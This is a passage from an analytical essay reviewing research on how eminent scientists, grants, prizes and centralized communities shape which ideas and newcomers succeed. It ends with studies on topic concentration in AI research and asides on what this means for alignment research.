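| Collaborators' share of the subfield's grants | 9% | 19% |

More outsiders entered a field when the star who died was more eminent, as we would expect if stars deter entry. Fewer entered where researchers already agreed on their questions and methods or mostly worked with each other. Fewer also entered where the star's collaborators controlled more grants, sat on review panels or wrote many editorials, which the study uses as a sign of influence at journals.

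These comparisons are correlations. Stars may die more or less at random, but funding and close-knit subfields aren't randomly distributed among them, and such subfields probably differ in other ways too. Many of the differences could also be due to chance. Azoulay and colleagues say that none of the three differences in coherence is statistically significant, and they rely on all three pointing the same way. The pattern also doesn't hold among less-cited stars, where Azoulay and colleagues often found little difference between the two halves, and entry was higher, not lower, when the star's collaborators sat on grant panels.

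The panel result gives deterrence some indirect support. After a highly cited star died, entry rose by 14 percent in subfields where few or none of the star's collaborators held panel seats. If panel members had been what kept newcomers out, the death should have made little difference in those subfields, so something else must have discouraged people while the star was alive.

Aaron Clauset, who studies scientific careers, suggests in Undark's article about the study, *Do the Deaths of Top Scientists Make Way for New Growth?* (2019), that a star doesn't have to exert any power to deter outsiders. In his view, it is enough that many colleagues have invested in her ideas and that attention stays on her while she lives. Zollman, whose network models led him to similar concerns, adds that scientists have more ideas than they have time to pursue, so they may drop a controversial one if getting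 a hearing for it would take a lot of effort.

The evidence that a star's fame keeps outsiders away is mixed. In the appendix, non-collaborators' papers rise by just 3 percent after the deaths of members of the national academies and Howard Hughes investigators, the most celebrated quarter of the sample. The estimate is imprecise, and the rise could be as large as 14 percent, but if reputation alone kept people away, one would expect the largest effect in this group. Of the four measures of eminence, grant money shows the clearest difference. That could reflect deterrence, but a well-funded star's death also leaves grants for others to win.

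Outsiders may also have stayed away because they expected the star to solve the problem first. This would still be deterrence, but much less harmful, since science would get the same result from the star. The appendix offers some support for this. More outsiders entered where the star's papers had used newer keywords and cited newer research than other papers in the subfield, which suggests that these stars were often ahead of their colleagues. However, the newcomers relied on literature from outside the subfield and often didn't cite the star, so she might not have had the same ideas even if she had lived longer.

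The study can't show what the newcomers were thinking because nobody asked them. Undark notes that they may not have known the star was dead. Journal editors may also have accepted more papers from unfamiliar authors because the star's collaborators were sending fewer.

### How firm the estimates are

Only 185 of the 452 stars died suddenly. Another 229 died after a long illness, which makes for a weaker natural experiment, and the cause is unclear for most of the rest. Azoulay and colleagues estimated the effects separately:

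| Papers by non-collaborators | After an expected death | After a sudden death |
|---|---|---|
| All papers | +14% | +3% |
| Bottom quarter by citations | +4% | −10% |
| 95th to 99th percentile | +24% | +28% |
| Top 1 percent | +40% | +36% |

The overall 8.6 percent rise therefore comes mainly from expected deaths, and the estimate for sudden deaths is indistinguishable from zero. The rise in highly cited papers is about the same in both groups, so the study is better evidence that a star's death changes which important papers appear than that it increases the number of papers.

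The overall estimate of 8.6 percent also depends on the method. It falls to about 5 or 6 percent, and is no longer clearly different from zero, if the analysis uses no living stars for comparison or only one comparison subfield for each dead star's subfield. It rises to 13 percent if the subfields are larger. When Azoulay and colleagues combine all of a star's subfields and analyse each star as a single case, the estimate is 28 percent. They call this very similar to the main result, although it is more than three times as large. The estimate is positive every time, but its size varies too much to put much weight on the exact figure.

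The researchers also considered whether the causation might have run the other way, with the stress of fighting off rivals contributing to stars' deaths. When they excluded the 14 percent of stars who died of heart attacks, the rise in non-collaborators' papers was slightly larger. If rivals had already been moving in, activity in the subfields should have picked up before the deaths, but in the main analysis it did not.

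### What the study says about Planck

Popular accounts often make the finding sound simpler and stronger than it is. Physics World's *Science flourishes when leading researchers die* describes all 452 deaths as unexpected. Discover's *The Death of a Prominent Scientist Can Actually Help Their Field* reports the 5 percent rise in total papers without mentioning its uncertainty. The changes of 8.6 and 20 percent are average differences between the years before and after a death, but Undark presents them as annual rates, which would compound into very large shifts within a decade.

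A typical subfield "grew" after a star's death only in the sense that it shrank less than it otherwise would have. In the raw data, activity in both groups of subfields peaked about two years before the star's death, or the equivalent date for a living star, and then declined, but more slowly where the star had died. Part of this rise and fall comes from the PubMed tool, which finds the most neighbours among papers published at about the same time as the original.

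The effect comes almost entirely from the deaths of younger stars. Non-collaborators' papers rose by 11 percent after the death of a star aged 60 or under, and by only 1 percent after the death of an older one. The second estimate is imprecise, and older stars may have lost much of their influence before they died, but the difference gives little support to Planck's claim that science has to wait for an older generation to die out. It also matters for arguments like the one in *Do Long-Lived Scientists Hold Back Their Disciplines?*, a forum post that suggests the study is relevant to whether people should try to extend human life.

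Azoulay and colleagues also followed the newcomers across all their research and found no increase in their total papers or grants. The extra work in a dead star's subfield replaced work on other topics, and nobody knows what the newcomers would have discovered there. Science benefits only if their work in the new subfield is more valuable than the work they would otherwise have done. The citations suggest that it might be, but they don't measure what the other fields lost.

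Azoulay and colleagues became more cautious about this. In the abstract of a working-paper version, they concluded that stars "tend to hold on to their exalted position a bit too long". They left that sentence out of the published abstract, and in the published paper they called the implications for social welfare ambiguous. A star who keeps newcomers out of a very young field might help it settle on shared methods and make progress. The prospect of leading a field may also encourage scientists to take risks early in their careers. Azoulay said in Lab Manager's *New Science Blooms after Star Researchers Die, Study Finds* that people do extraordinary things in the hope of getting to set their field's agenda.

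Some evidence supports the view that stars stay in charge too long. Entry after a star's death was about twice as large in subfields that had been relatively quiet in the preceding years as in busy ones. The appendix also shows that living stars produce their most highly cited papers before their overall output peaks, and that the number of such papers then drops steeply. These findings give reason to suspect harm but don't measure it. Azoulay told Undark that "we don't really know" whether the newcomers are turning against the star.

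### Later uses of the result

Azoulay and colleagues publicly archived their data in December 2019. Since then, other researchers have tended to build on the finding instead of repeating the test with different scientists. *Limited Diffusion of Scientific Knowledge Forecasts Collapse* (2023) uses the same kind of subfields to study why scientific attention to a topic collapses, and treats a star's death as a background influence to adjust for. *The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science* (2024) cites the result to support its argument that researchers in a homogeneous field easily confirm each other's findings because they share assumptions, methods and data.

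Some interpretations go further than the evidence. *The Social Abduction of Science* (2021) takes the pattern to suggest that conservative forces in a field resist outsiders' ideas, which makes outsiders' choice to stay away sound like resistance by insiders. *Innovation by Displacement* (2025) says the study empirically confirms Planck's claim, despite the weak effect for older stars and the lack of evidence that newcomers overturned anything.

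It is less clear whether other kinds of departure have the same effect. A retired star can still referee papers, advise her former students and criticize newcomers at conferences, so her retirement may encourage fewer outsiders to enter the field than her death would. Moser, Voena and Waldinger found that the arrival of émigré chemists in the United States also drew new researchers into the chemists' fields. An eminent scientist may attract people to a subject that is new to a country but deter them from one that she already dominates.

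### Where insiders may take over instead

Biomedicine is unusually open to newcomers in that most of its researchers work in small, fairly independent subfields, and a scientist with an ordinary laboratory and a grant can start work on a new topic. Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results to fields with a different structure. Where scientists work alone or in very small groups, newcomers may find it easier to enter even while a star is alive. In industry, the market also influences which approaches people pursue.

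They expect the opposite pattern where research requires expensive, specialized equipment, as in some of the physical sciences. Whoever controls the equipment decides who can work in the field, and the rules for access are likely to favour the dead leader's colleagues. A laboratory that trains advanced AI on scarce computing power would be closer to such a field than to yeast genetics.

The closest thing to a test within biomedicine comes from the tenth of subfields that rely heavily on large clinical trials, which need expensive organizations to recruit and monitor patients. Azoulay and colleagues found that non-collaborators in these subfields published 9 percent more papers after a star died, compared with 10 percent more elsewhere. The estimate is imprecise, but it shows that high costs don't always keep newcomers out. The result doesn't extend to cases where one group controls the only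 machine, because many hospitals can take part in trials, whereas a particle accelerator has a single management.

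## Grant thresholds, prizes and blinded review as tests of the Matthew effect

When a star scientist dies, her standing stops influencing the field. Other researchers have studied the opposite change, in which a scientist suddenly gains standing by winning a grant or a prize. The award does not change the quality of her earlier work, so any extra credit that work then receives comes from the award.

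### Merton's laureates

In *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), the sociologist Merton named the effect after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew about the rich gaining more and the poor losing even what they have. He meant that well-known scientists get more recognition for the same contribution than scientists who are not yet well known.

Robert Merton's main evidence for the Matthew effect was the sociologist Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates in the United States. The laureates said that when a famous scientist and an unknown one write a paper together, readers credit the famous one. The famous one also usually gets the credit when the two make the same discovery separately. One physicist said that early in his career it irritated him that famous physicists got the credit for things he had also worked out, and that he later suspected he was getting credit for other people's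 ideas.

Merton trusted this testimony because the laureates had themselves benefited from the unfairness they described. But recollections can't show how large the advantage is, and Merton admitted that almost nobody knew how often editors and referees favoured famous authors. He had only anecdotes, such as one about the physicist Lord Rayleigh. A British Association committee turned down one of Rayleigh's papers when his name had come off the manuscript, then found merit in it after learning he had written it.

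Merton also thought the effect could help science. One study had found that each chemist read only about half of 1 percent of the articles in chemistry journals, so readers needed a way to choose, and a respected name could be a sensible guide. A discovery might therefore spread faster if a famous scientist announced it. He thought the harm began when readers let the name replace their own judgement.

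### How equals end up unequal

Some scientists are better than others, so unequal recognition doesn't prove that the Matthew effect exists. But a model called the Pólya urn shows that large inequalities can also arise between equally good scientists.

Suppose an urn contains one red ball and one blue ball, which represent two equally good scientists. Someone draws a ball at random, then puts it back with another of the same colour. Each added ball represents an award, so each scientist's chance of winning the next award equals her share of the balls. The chance that red wins the first two awards is 1/2 × 2/3, or one third. Blue has the same chance, so the chance that they win one each is also one third.

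The same pattern holds for any number of awards, n. Any particular sequence in which red wins k of them has probability k!(n − k)!/(n + 1)!, and there are n!/(k!(n − k)!) such sequences. The chance that red wins exactly k awards is therefore 1/(n + 1), whatever k is. In the long run, red's share settles at a value equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. Each scientist has a 0.2 chance of ending up with at least 80 percent, so the chance that one of them does is 0.4. If a coin toss decided each award instead, the chance of either scientist winning at least 80 of the first 100 would be about one in a billion.

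Early luck matters most. Whoever wins the first award has a 75 percent chance of ending up with the larger share. If both scientists already have a solid record, so that each starts with ten balls instead of one, the chance that one of them ends up with at least 80 percent falls from 40 percent to 0.3 percent.

The balls could also stand for researchers who join one of two approaches, with each newcomer more likely to pick the one that has more followers. Four fifths of the researchers in a young field could then end up using one of two equally good approaches by luck alone. A later observer would find it hard to tell this outcome from a choice based on merit.

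### Just above and just below a grant threshold

To separate luck from merit, *The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) studied the main Dutch grant programme for young scientists. Reviewers score the applicants, and everyone above a cutoff wins a grant. The study compared the two lowest-ranked winners in each competition with the two highest-ranked losers. This method, called regression discontinuity, assumes that applicants so close to the cutoff are about equally good, so any later gap between them comes from the grant.

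| Later outcome | Narrowly missed the early grant | Narrowly won it |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for a mid-career grant | 40% | 59% |
| Won a mid-career grant | 10% | 26% |
| Held a full professorship in 2018 | 19% | 28% |

Over the next eight years, narrow winners received more than twice as much grant money as narrow losers, a difference of about €180,000, not counting the €250,000 early grant itself. Bol and colleagues found no such jump between neighbouring ranks elsewhere in the list.

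Applicants who narrowly won a grant didn't go on to publish more or collect more citations than those who narrowly lost, so they don't seem to have won later grants by achieving more with the first grant. Later reviewers may have been impressed by the award itself, or the winners may have had more time to write a good proposal.

Part of the gap arose because losers stopped applying, though, as with deterrence, nobody excluded them. With each group's success rate unchanged, the gap in mid-career grants would have been about 30 percent smaller if losers had applied as often as winners, and about half as large if winners had applied as rarely as losers.

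Outside the Netherlands the effect looks much smaller. In *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding*, Traag, Brady and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with almost 110,000 applications to 14 programmes run by six funders in Europe and North America. Among all applicants, 26 percent of early winners later won another grant, compared with 15 percent of early losers. Near the cutoff the figures were 20 and 18 percent, and the analysis gave a probability of about 9 percent that the true difference was zero or favoured early losers. Most of these programmes had no sharp cutoff, and Traag and colleagues could follow applicants only within a single funder, so they may have understated or overstated the effect.

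Bol and colleagues also modeled all the applicants, not just those near the cutoff. In this model, an average applicant had a 36 percent chance of applying again within five years after winning and a 29 percent chance after losing. Winning didn't raise later review scores. If these results are right, the Matthew effect in funding arises more from losing applicants being discouraged than from reviewers being biased, and funders could reduce it by inviting promising applicants who lost to try again. Bol and colleagues suggest telling unsuccessful applicants how close they came.

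### Near misses who did better

One well-known study seems to contradict this. Dashun Wang and colleagues followed young scientists for ten years after they applied for National Institutes of Health grants, and found that those who had narrowly missed a grant later outperformed those who had narrowly won one (Physics World, *Early-career failure can lead to future success, according to US study*, 2019).

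Wang, Jones and Wang also found that near misses were more likely than winners to disappear from the agency's system, so those who remained may have been unusually strong. To allow for this, they removed the weakest winners until the same share of each group was left, and the near misses still did better. Traag and colleagues reply that this doesn't fully solve the problem. If losers apply again only when their work is going well, while winners apply again regardless, the returning losers will look better even if they learned nothing from failing. When Traag and colleagues counted everyone near the cutoff, including those who never applied again, they found no clear difference in citations. In a public review of *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding*, one referee wrote that the advantage of near misses seemed to come from just one of the six funders, the Austrian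 Science Fund.

Even if failure improves some scientists, this wouldn't refute the Matthew effect, which concerns the rewards people get for work of a given quality. If scientists who narrowly miss a grant go on to do better work than the winners and still receive less money, the misallocation is worse than it would be if their work were equally good.

### Prizes and papers already in print

A prize awarded after a paper is published can change how readers see the paper but not its content. Azoulay, Stuart and Wang (2012), in *Matthew*, used this to study 424 life scientists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute appointed as investigators between 1984 and 2003. They matched each of 3,636 papers that these scientists had published before their appointment with a paper by another scientist who had won a prize early in their career. Both papers in each pair appeared in the same journal and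 year, with a similar number of authors and a nearly identical citation record up to the appointment.

After the appointment, papers the investigators had already published gained only slightly more citations than their matches. Papers published two or more years before the appointment gained no more than their matches. The effect came mostly from papers published in the year just before the appointment. Over the next ten years, these averaged 24 more citations than their matches, which averaged 68. That difference would move a paper from the 72nd to the 81st percentile. Azoulay told MIT News that the effect of status was real but not "overwhelming".

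Even the result for recent papers is open to doubt. A paper in its first year has hardly any citation record, so the matching is least reliable where the effect appears. The selection committee may have recognised good recent work before citations could reflect it. Azoulay and colleagues found that eminent scientists, the group from which the committee came, did not account for the extra citations, but this doesn't rule out that the committee chose well.

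The boost was about twice as large for papers in less prestigious journals. It was also larger for papers on newer topics, papers that drew on other fields, and winners who had been less eminent. Readers therefore seem to rely on an author's status most when they find the work hard to judge. In alignment, where researchers disagree about what would count as success, an author's reputation may matter more than it did for most of these papers.

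The comparison also shows how easily researchers can overestimate the Matthew effect. When Azoulay and colleagues matched papers written after the appointment only on the scientists' records and a few basic features of the papers, the investigators' papers had 12 percent more citations. When they also required both papers in a pair to come from the same journal, that difference shrank by more than a third.

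### Hiding the author's name

Experiments with names are more direct, because the text stays the same. Azoulay and colleagues describe a natural experiment that Simcoe and Waguespack (2011) studied at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet. Announcements of new proposals sometimes shortened the author list to "et al.", which hid some names more or less at random. People were less likely to download a proposal when the hidden name was a high-status author's than when it was a low-status author's.

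Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Nobel and Novice*, experimentally varied which author's name reviewers saw on a finance paper by a Nobel laureate and a little-known research associate. They invited more than 3,300 researchers to review it. Rejection was recommended by 23 percent of reviewers who saw only the laureate's name, 48 percent who saw no name and 65 percent who saw only the associate's. Compared with showing no name, showing the laureate's lowered the rejection rate by 25 points, and showing the associate's raised it by 17.

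These differences are large, but they come from reviews of a single paper. More people agreed to review it when they saw the laureate's name, so the groups of reviewers may have differed in other ways. The penalty for the unknown author is still hard to defend, because reviewers who saw no name had no reason to assume the author was famous.

In *Reviewer Bias in Single- versus Double-Blind Peer Review* (2017), Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin tested reviewing across a whole conference on web search and data mining. Each paper had four reviewers, two of whom could see the authors' names. Seeing the names multiplied the odds of a favourable recommendation by 1.63 for famous authors, 1.58 for top universities and 2.10 for top companies. If a reviewer who can't see the names has a 20 percent chance of recommending a paper, seeing them would raise that chance to 29, 28 and 34 percent respectively. Reviewers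 who saw names were also more likely to ask to review papers from prominent institutions.

Reviewers have more room for this bias when they judge people as well as papers. Bol and colleagues note that panels for personal grants have explicit instructions to consider an applicant's past achievements, so hiding the name would defeat part of the purpose. The head of a research project has the same difficulty because she usually knows whose proposal she is reading.

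### When past success deserves a reward

Favouring past winners can be reasonable. Suppose half of all applicants are strong and win 30 percent of the grants they apply for, while the other half are weak and win 10 percent. A reviewer who knows only that someone won her last application should raise the probability that she is strong from 50 to 75 percent. If she lost, the reviewer should lower it to 44 percent.

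Near a cutoff, however, a win carries hardly any information, because the winner and the loser had almost the same score. A reviewer who sees the award but not the scores can't know this, so she will treat the two very differently, even though her rule of favoring past winners works well on average. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* accepts that we should expect some Matthew effect when researchers differ in quality, but warns that feedback can exaggerate those differences.

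A separate argument for spreading money more widely comes from Fortin and Currie (2013). In *Big Science vs. Little Science*, they found that among university researchers in three disciplines in Canada, those with larger grants had less impact per dollar. This is a correlation, and it doesn't mean that everyone should get the same amount. If output grows with the square root of funding, for instance, the best division gives a scientist who is twice as able as another four times as much money. Giving the two equal amounts would reduce their combined output by about 5 percent, as would dividing the money four to one between two equally able scientists.

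On these assumptions the Matthew effect is unfair but not very wasteful, as long as both scientists are doing the same sort of work. If they are pursuing rival approaches, a funder who denies one of them money may lose a line of research that nobody else will take up.

### From a person's advantage to an approach's

Most of these experiments measure an advantage to a person rather than to an approach. A Dutch grant winner can change her topic and keep her better prospects. The laureate's name would presumably have helped a paper that argued the opposite. Such favouritism entrenches an approach only if the favoured person stays with it or persuades others to adopt it.

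Merton thought that great scientists often persuade others. In his account, Freud made psychologists pay attention to ideas that many other people had also had, and the influence of such figures can outlive them in schools of thought and research institutes. The conference experiment may also be relevant to which approaches gain favour, because a reviewer who favours a few companies and universities also favours whatever methods they prefer.

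The most direct evidence comes from Jin, Ma and Uzzi (2021), in *Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics*. They linked 405 prizes to 11,539 topics on which the winners had published at least ten papers. They then matched each topic to five others in the same discipline that had grown at the same rate for the previous ten years. Ten years after a prize, the winning topics had these leads over their matches:

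| Yearly measure | Lead after ten years |
|---|---|
| Papers | 40% |
| Citations | 33% |
| Scientists who continued to work on the topic | 55% |
| Scientists new to the topic | 37% |
| Highly cited scientists from across the discipline | 47% |

Almost half of the newcomers were publishing for the first time. In a subsample of topics funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the prizewinning topics received no more NIH money after the prize than before, so NIH grants don't explain the growth. Growth was greater when the prize came with money, honoured recent research or was specific to one discipline.

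These leads are much larger than the boost to individual scientists' older papers, but the evidence that prizes caused them is weaker. Jin and colleagues describe their test as non-causal. The experts on prize committees may see that a topic is about to grow quickly before its publication figures show it. The matched topics could also have lost researchers to the winning ones, and their decline would then account for part of each lead. Jin and colleagues cite earlier work which found that papers by scientists who had competed for a prize and lost received fewer citations than expected afterwards.

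A topic is also broader than an approach, so a prize for one method of treating a disease may make the topic grow by drawing people who want to try a different method. In the topics that grew most, newcomers came from a wider range of earlier subjects than newcomers to the matched topics did. This fits what happened after stars died, when outsiders brought in ideas from other fields. The growth doesn't show that newcomers will enter a topic while its star is still active in it, because prizewinners tend to move on to new topics after winning, as Jin and colleagues note.

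## Measurements of centralized fields and hierarchical teams

Studies of scientists' deaths and prizes measure the effects of a change in one person's standing, but they don't test whether communities that depend on a few people do less reliable or less original work. To test this, researchers have used databases of papers and citations to compare thousands of communities and millions of teams. These samples are far larger than those of the natural experiments, but without an event like a sudden death, the comparisons can't show whether centralization or hierarchy causes any differences.

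### How often centralized communities are right

*Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results* (Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans, 2019) tests whether published claims hold up, whereas most of these studies measure how much attention papers get. It examines 51,292 claims that a particular drug raises or lowers the activity of a particular human gene. It compares them with results from LINCS L1000, a programme in which robots exposed cells to thousands of compounds and recorded how the genes responded. A claim counted as replicated if the gene responded in the direction claimed.

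The published claims were right 56 percent of the time, compared with about half for guesswork. The figure rose to 60 percent for effects that were consistent across doses and cell types. Yet 93 percent of published findings agreed on the direction of an effect. Two papers on the same claim disagreed 11 percent of the time if they had no authors in common, but only 1 percent if they shared one.

Danchev and colleagues studied centralization in 2,493 claims that were supported by more than one paper and concerned consistent effects. They measured how unequally authors had contributed to the papers on each claim, using the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality. It is zero if every author wrote the same number of papers and rises as a few people write a larger share. One claim with ten supporting papers, most of them by a small group, scored 0.28. Another, with six papers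 by authors who had contributed about equally, scored 0.12.

The odds that a claim replicated were 0.36 times as high in the most centralized communities as in the least centralized ones. For example, if a claim from the least centralized communities had a 75 percent chance of replicating, one from the most centralized would have a 52 percent chance. Among claims with many supporting papers, those from decentralized communities had about a 45 percent higher predicted probability of replicating. A widely supported claim from a centralized community was about as likely to replicate as a claim that had appeared in only one paper. We would expect this if the later papers mostly repeated the first one's errors.

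Papers in centralized literatures also tended to use similar methods and cite the same earlier work, so it is hard to tell whether the errors came from a dominant scientist's influence or from a shared faulty method. Doubtful-looking claims could also cause centralization, if outsiders ignore them and leave them to the people who first made them. Danchev and colleagues suspect that outsiders are discouraged. When the same authors wrote the first paper on a claim and the first confirmation of it, the community that later formed around the claim was much more centralized. Part of this pattern is automatic, though, because anyone who wrote both papers raises the centralization score.

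The robots' results also contain errors, but those errors don't depend on what any group of scientists expects to find. Alignment researchers have no comparable source of evidence about how more capable systems will behave.

### Large fields and their most cited papers

A paper can also be a hub. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, studied 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. They argue that when too many papers appear, overloaded readers judge each one by its relation to famous work, so authors write with that work in mind. They also argue that new ideas compete for attention, and none gets enough to spread through the field.

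Their results fit this account. The correlation between one year's ranking of the 50 most cited papers and the next year's is about 0.25 in a subject that publishes 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 in one that publishes 100,000. A correlation of 1 would mean that the order never changed. In electrical and electronic engineering, the top 1 percent of papers received 8.6 percent of the citations when the field published 10,000 papers a year and 16.7 percent when it published 100,000. In the largest fields, the most cited papers received the same number of citations each year, while papers just outside the top 1 percent received about 17 percent fewer each year.

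In large fields, new papers rarely joined the most cited, and those that did rose quickly. Among papers published in 1980 that ever reached the top 0.1 percent by citations, getting there typically took nine years in a small field but less than one year in the largest. A good idea that needs a decade to gain acceptance therefore seems to have a worse chance in a large field.

Large fields also tend to be old, and researchers may keep citing the same papers because those papers are right. In *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, Chu and Evans tried to separate size from age by following each subject over time and adjusting for the calendar year. A tenfold increase in papers then raised the correlation by 0.09, about as much as 15 years of ageing. At that rate, a hundredfold increase would raise it by 0.18, whereas small and large fields differed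 by 0.49 in the simpler comparison. Much of that gap may therefore come from age or other differences between subjects. Chu and Evans accept that fields may instead grow because they have found a productive set of ideas.

Scientists change their citation habits as a field grows. In electrical and electronic engineering, the same author's citations were about two percentage points more likely to go to the 1 percent of papers cited most when the field was ten times larger. The dominance of old papers therefore doesn't depend on an older generation refusing to read new work or on a powerful person keeping rivals out.

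### The disruption index

Chu and Evans also found that papers in large fields were less likely to displace earlier work. They used the standard disruption index, while Azoulay and colleagues used a variant of it for newcomers after a star's death. The standard index also includes in its denominator later papers that cite the new paper's references but not the new paper itself. In both versions, a positive score suggests that the paper displaced earlier work, and a negative score suggests that it developed that work.

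If 12 later papers cite only the new paper, 4 cite it together with at least one of its references, and 24 cite only the references, the disruption index is (12 − 4)/(12 + 4 + 24), or 0.2. If the new paper had also cited a popular paper, the index could be much lower. For example, if 3 of the 12 also cite the popular paper, and another 20 papers cite it but not the new one, the index would be (9 − 7)/(9 + 7 + 44), or 0.03, although the discovery is the same.

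This sensitivity matters because several well-known results rest on the index. Chu and Evans predicted that 49 percent of papers would have a positive score in a field publishing 1,000 papers a year, but only 13 percent in one publishing 100,000. *Pandora's Box* (2023) describes a survey of 25 million papers and 3.9 million patents that used a similar index and found no increase in innovation to match the growth in research. If reference lists are longer in larger fields or later years, the formula could account for part of these results. The findings on the ranking of the most cited papers don't use the index, so they don't have this problem.

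### Small and large teams

The best-known claim based on the index is that small teams disrupt science while large teams develop it. Wu, Wang and Evans made this claim in *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It*, a 2017 draft with data on more than 50 million teams, and published it in *Nature* in 2019. According to *Investing for Discovery in Astronomy* (2019), the published study covered 65 million papers, patents and pieces of software. It found that small teams tended to build on older, less popular ideas and large teams on recent, prominent ones. It recommended supporting both, since large teams often develop what small ones discover.

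In *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, Huang and Xie (2026) argue that larger teams score as less disruptive mostly because of their reference lists. In their data on 47 million papers, larger teams cited more references, and the average disruption index fell steeply as lists grew to about 30 references. When they randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers to match the length of single authors' lists, larger teams scored as more disruptive. They don't treat this as proof of causation, because deleting references also changes which earlier work a paper is compared with.

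They then proposed a new index, which scores a paper against one reference at a time and averages the scores. On this measure, disruption rises from 0.19 for single authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more. They tested the index on six collections of celebrated papers, including Nobel Prize-winning work. A celebrated paper outscored a randomly chosen ordinary one 94 to 98 percent of the time on the new index, compared with 26 to 79 percent on the old one.

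In *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*, Lin, Yang and Wu (2026) defend the original finding, which Wu co-authored. They object that the new index classes almost every important paper as disruptive. For example, Davis and colleagues made a Bose–Einstein condensate, a state of matter that forms near absolute zero, from sodium atoms in 1995. Another group had recently made the first such condensate, using rubidium, so the Davis paper extended an existing discovery. It scores −0.55 on the old index but +0.61 on the new one. Of 107 Nobel-winning papers with negative scores on the old index, 106 have positive scores on the new one.

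A famous paper gets a high average score regardless of its effect on earlier ideas, because most of its references are cited much less than it is. If 100 papers cite a new paper and only 20 have ever cited one of its references, at most 20 can cite both, so the score against that reference can't be lower than (80 − 20)/100, or 0.6. Papers by larger teams also tend to get more citations, so the rise from 0.19 to 0.25 may partly reflect how well known those papers are.

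Lin and colleagues also compared papers with exactly 20, 30 or 40 references. Teams were still more likely than single authors to score in the bottom 5 percent of the old index, especially teams of ten or more. This is evidence that large teams do more of the work that strongly develops existing ideas, but not that small teams do more of the highly disruptive work. The two sides also disagree about whether the old index is linked to the length of reference lists. Lin and colleagues found no consistent link in 9.4 million articles, although both sides took their papers from the same database. According to Huang and Xie, Petersen and colleagues (2025) found that the disadvantage of large teams largely disappeared after adjusting for the numbers of references and citations. These disputes make the index a weak basis for deciding how large a research team should be.

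### Flat and hierarchical teams

Two teams of the same size can be organized very differently. Xu, Wu and Evans (2022), in *Flat teams drive scientific innovation*, collected statements of what each author had done from 89,575 papers in four journals. They classed authors as leaders if they had, for example, conceived the study, supervised it or written it up, and calculated the share of leaders in each team. If two of eight authors designed a study and wrote the paper while the rest collected data or commented, the share is 0.25. The average share was about 0.4.

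Xu and colleagues then trained a model to estimate this share for 16.4 million papers without such statements. Its estimates correlated at 0.66 with the reported shares, so they accounted for a little under half of the variation.

Flat teams, which have a high share of leaders, were more likely than hierarchical teams to combine topics that rarely appear together, and less likely to develop existing ideas. The pattern held when the same scientist moved between teams of the same size, so it doesn't arise only because more original people prefer flat teams. Of the two findings, only the one about developing existing ideas relies on the disputed index. The article plots these differences but doesn't state most of their sizes.

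Papers from hierarchical teams received more citations in their first ten years, but papers from flat teams had more influence after twenty. A funder who judged both after five years would therefore tend to prefer the hierarchical team. Leaders also published more when they ran hierarchical teams, which gives them a personal reason to keep the hierarchy. Their supporting staff published less. The share of teams in which fewer than half the authors were leaders rose from 50 percent in 1950 to 70 percent in 2015.

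Xu and colleagues say that the causality remains unclear. The same scientist may join a hierarchical team when a problem requires one and a flat team when it doesn't. *North-south scientific collaborations on research datasets* notes that a chain of command can help to manage specialized, interlocking tasks. Its examples include the particle physics laboratory CERN, the Apollo space programme and the gravitational-wave observatory LIGO. A flat team of five couldn't have built LIGO, however original its members. But LIGO also contains smaller and flatter groups, so a project can have strict central control over its main equipment without organizing all its research that way. Such coordination is probably more necessary for training a very large AI model than for thinking of new approaches to alignment.

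### Concentration of topics in AI research

AI research has recently converged on one kind of system. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) tracks topics at five publication venues from 2017 to 2025. The ranking of topics changed abruptly at all five after 2022. At a venue for research on human language, the number of papers on large language models stayed almost flat until 2022, then reached about 445 in 2025. The number of papers on older, more specific tasks stagnated, so their share fell as the venue grew.

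*The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (2026) covers a wider range of journals and conferences. It divides AI research into 150 topics, of which roughly 45 were rising in popularity, 71 were stable and 34 were declining. It suggests that deep learning, the family of methods behind language models, may have overshadowed other topics.

Neither study shows that anyone suppressed the declining topics. One general model can now do many tasks that used to need separate systems, so researchers had a good reason to change topics. New specialities have also appeared within the dominant topic, such as models that look up documents before they answer or handle images as well as text. Work on language models could therefore be quite diverse even if it made up most of the field. A count of topics could likewise put most current alignment approaches under a single heading, because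 researchers test them on the same kind of model.

### Whether AI tools narrow other sciences

In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024), Hao, Xu and colleagues identified 310,957 papers that used AI among 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences. They placed each paper in a mathematical space where papers on similar subjects lie close together, then measured how far samples of papers spread out. Samples of AI papers spread out 4.63 percent less than samples of other papers. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22 percent less likely to cite each other than papers that cited the same non-AI paper, which suggests that many people work on the same popular problem without building on each other's work.

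Hao and colleagues found that AI use was concentrated in areas with plenty of data, and that a topic's popularity and funding priority made almost no difference. Scientists seem to be converging on convenient problems more than deferring to a leader. They also have strong personal incentives to use AI, as those who did published three times as many papers and received almost five times as many citations, although Hao and colleagues can't be sure that AI caused these gains.

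Their evidence doesn't show that science as a whole has contracted. They compared AI papers with other papers, and AI papers were only 0.75 percent of the total, so the rest of science could have stayed as broad as before. Some of the similarity may come from shared terms such as "neural network" rather than shared questions.

*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) finds that papers using AI tend to be more novel and more cited, depending on how their authors use it. Greater novelty is compatible with less diversity across papers, because papers can each differ from earlier work and still closely resemble one another. In the simulation by Fazelpour and colleagues, shared AI advice made research practices less diverse even when it improved results.

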